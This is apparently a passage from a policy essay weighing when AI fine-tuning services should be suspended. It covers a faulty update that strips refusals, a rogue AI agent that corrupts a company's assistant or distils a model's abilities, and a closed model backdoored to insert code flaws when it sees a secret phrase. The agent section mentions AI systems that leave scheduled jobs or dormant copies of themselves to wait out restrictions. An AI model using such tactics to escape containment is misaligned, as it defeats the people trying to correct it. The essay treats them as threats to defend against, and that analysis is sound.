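It is also unclear when to lift a suspension aimed at such a group. Gruetzemacher argues that measures against an intelligent adversary should stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone, because lifting them earlier restores the original danger. He is writing about AI systems that escape control, but the point applies to people too. Once a group has moved to its own servers, the provider cannot check whether it is still a threat.

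#### A fault in one provider's fine-tuning process

A software update at a provider might silently remove the safe examples that the provider normally mixes into customers' data, so that every model trained afterwards loses most of its refusals. Nobody intends harm in this case, and a customer who switches to another provider avoids the fault, so q is low even if nearly everyone switches. It isn't zero, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety.

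A suspension suits this emergency best, and the percentage in the table is only part of the reason. Almost every job it stops would have produced a defective model, so honest customers lose little. In the other emergencies, it stops many honest jobs to reach a few harmful ones. A provider can also act without persuading its competitors to join. Customers who wait get a sound model afterwards, so the suspension prevents the harm rather than postponing it.

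The suspension stops new faulty models from being added but leaves the existing ones running. If the fault began 20 days before anyone noticed, a service that gains 100 models a day already has 2,000 faulty ones. Over a ten-day suspension, those models would run for 20,000 model-days, while the models the suspension blocks would have run for about 5,000. Even if no customer switched, refusing new jobs would prevent only a fifth of the harm. If the provider noticed the fault after one day, refusing new jobs would prevent 83 percent.

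So the claim that a suspension does the most in this case is true for new models, but it is true overall only if the provider finds the fault quickly. Otherwise, disabling existing derivatives matters more. Disabling them should be easier than in most recalls, because the provider knows when the faulty update went live and can select every job that ran after it. Tse and colleagues note that the host of a proprietary model can roll out a fix everywhere, whereas a fix for an open model reaches only those who choose to install it. The base model is sound, so it can stay in service and temporarily replace the disabled derivatives.

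The suspension needs to last only until the provider has corrected the process and tested some new models, which might take days. It would work like one of Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers. He recommends that systems restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. For a fine-tuning service, that could mean accepting jobs again but testing every fine-tuned model before release.

#### An agent using a training service

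An AI agent that is corrupting a company's assistant has no good substitute for the company's fine-tuning account. Refusing new fine-tuning jobs therefore stops nearly all further changes. The suspension leaves the altered assistant running, so the company still has to disable it and return to a clean checkpoint.

An agent that is trying to copy a model's abilities can switch to distillation, which only cutting off its inference would stop.

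In both cases, revoking the agent's credentials would be better than suspending the whole service. A general suspension makes sense for the hours or days when nobody knows how many accounts the agent controls. Reopening is risky because an agent could leave behind a scheduled job that starts when training resumes. Gruetzemacher describes a more elaborate scenario in which a contained system hides dormant copies of itself and waits for restrictions to relax. The provider should therefore clear the queue and replace the credentials before it accepts new jobs.

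#### An untrustworthy base model

Suppose investigators discover that a closed model has a hidden backdoor, so that a secret phrase makes it insert flaws into the code it writes. Customers who can't fine-tune the model will probably use the ordinary version, which has the same backdoor. If they all do, the suspension prevents none of the harm.

The effective measure is to withdraw the faulty base model and all its derivatives until the base model is replaced. Disabling only the derivatives would send their users to the same faulty base model. Suspending fine-tuning could even do slight harm by blocking a customer who hoped to train the fault away, though retraining is an unreliable repair, as the repaired versions of GPT-4o showed.

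A suspension does least here, with one exception. Results from Wang's team suggest that a slightly misaligned base model could behave acceptably until customers train it. Refusing new jobs would then help in much the same way as it does when the fine-tuning process is faulty. The provider would still have to disable existing fine-tuned models, and it could reopen training only on a different base model.

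### Acting on weak evidence

In an emergency, officials may not know for days which of these situations they face. They might still suspend fine-tuning, because a week's pause would do little harm if few customers depend on new training jobs and existing models keep running. Even a small chance of preventing a serious attack could then justify it. Anderljung and Hazell make a related argument about AI models that could help to design poisons. They accept that determined people could train their own models, but think it is still desirable to reduce the number of people able to cause harm.

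A pause also gives the provider time to test existing models, compare training files and trace suspicious accounts while no new models are appearing. This would be most useful if the cause turned out to be a fault or an agent, since the provider could repair either without having to outlast a human opponent.

To preserve evidence, the provider would also have to block deletions at the moment it suspends new jobs, because the suspension alone doesn't stop a customer from deleting an existing model or training file. The provider might learn more by continuing to accept uploads and jobs while withholding the results. Anderljung and Hazell observe that measures for detecting misuse often work best when their details, and sometimes their existence, are not widely known, and a public announcement removes that advantage.

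The objection to this is that a visible measure can take the place of a stronger one. Officials in a crisis have limited time, and an order that stops fine-tuning across the industry looks decisive, so it may reduce the pressure to take measures that are slower or harder to explain. Bommasani and colleagues argue that some interventions work better at choke points further along the path to harm. For a poison, officials could have chemical synthesis companies screen their orders, as Anderljung and Hazell propose. For a cyberattack, they could get the vulnerable software fixed or ask the large hosts of open models to refuse to host a dangerous derivative.

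The objection rests on a guess about how officials behave. It is weak when a provider stops its own faulty process, because the suspension is then part of the repair. It is strongest when the emergency involves a skilled group. If the government announced that fine-tuning had stopped, the group would carry on with an open model, and the companies whose software it was attacking would still have no warning.
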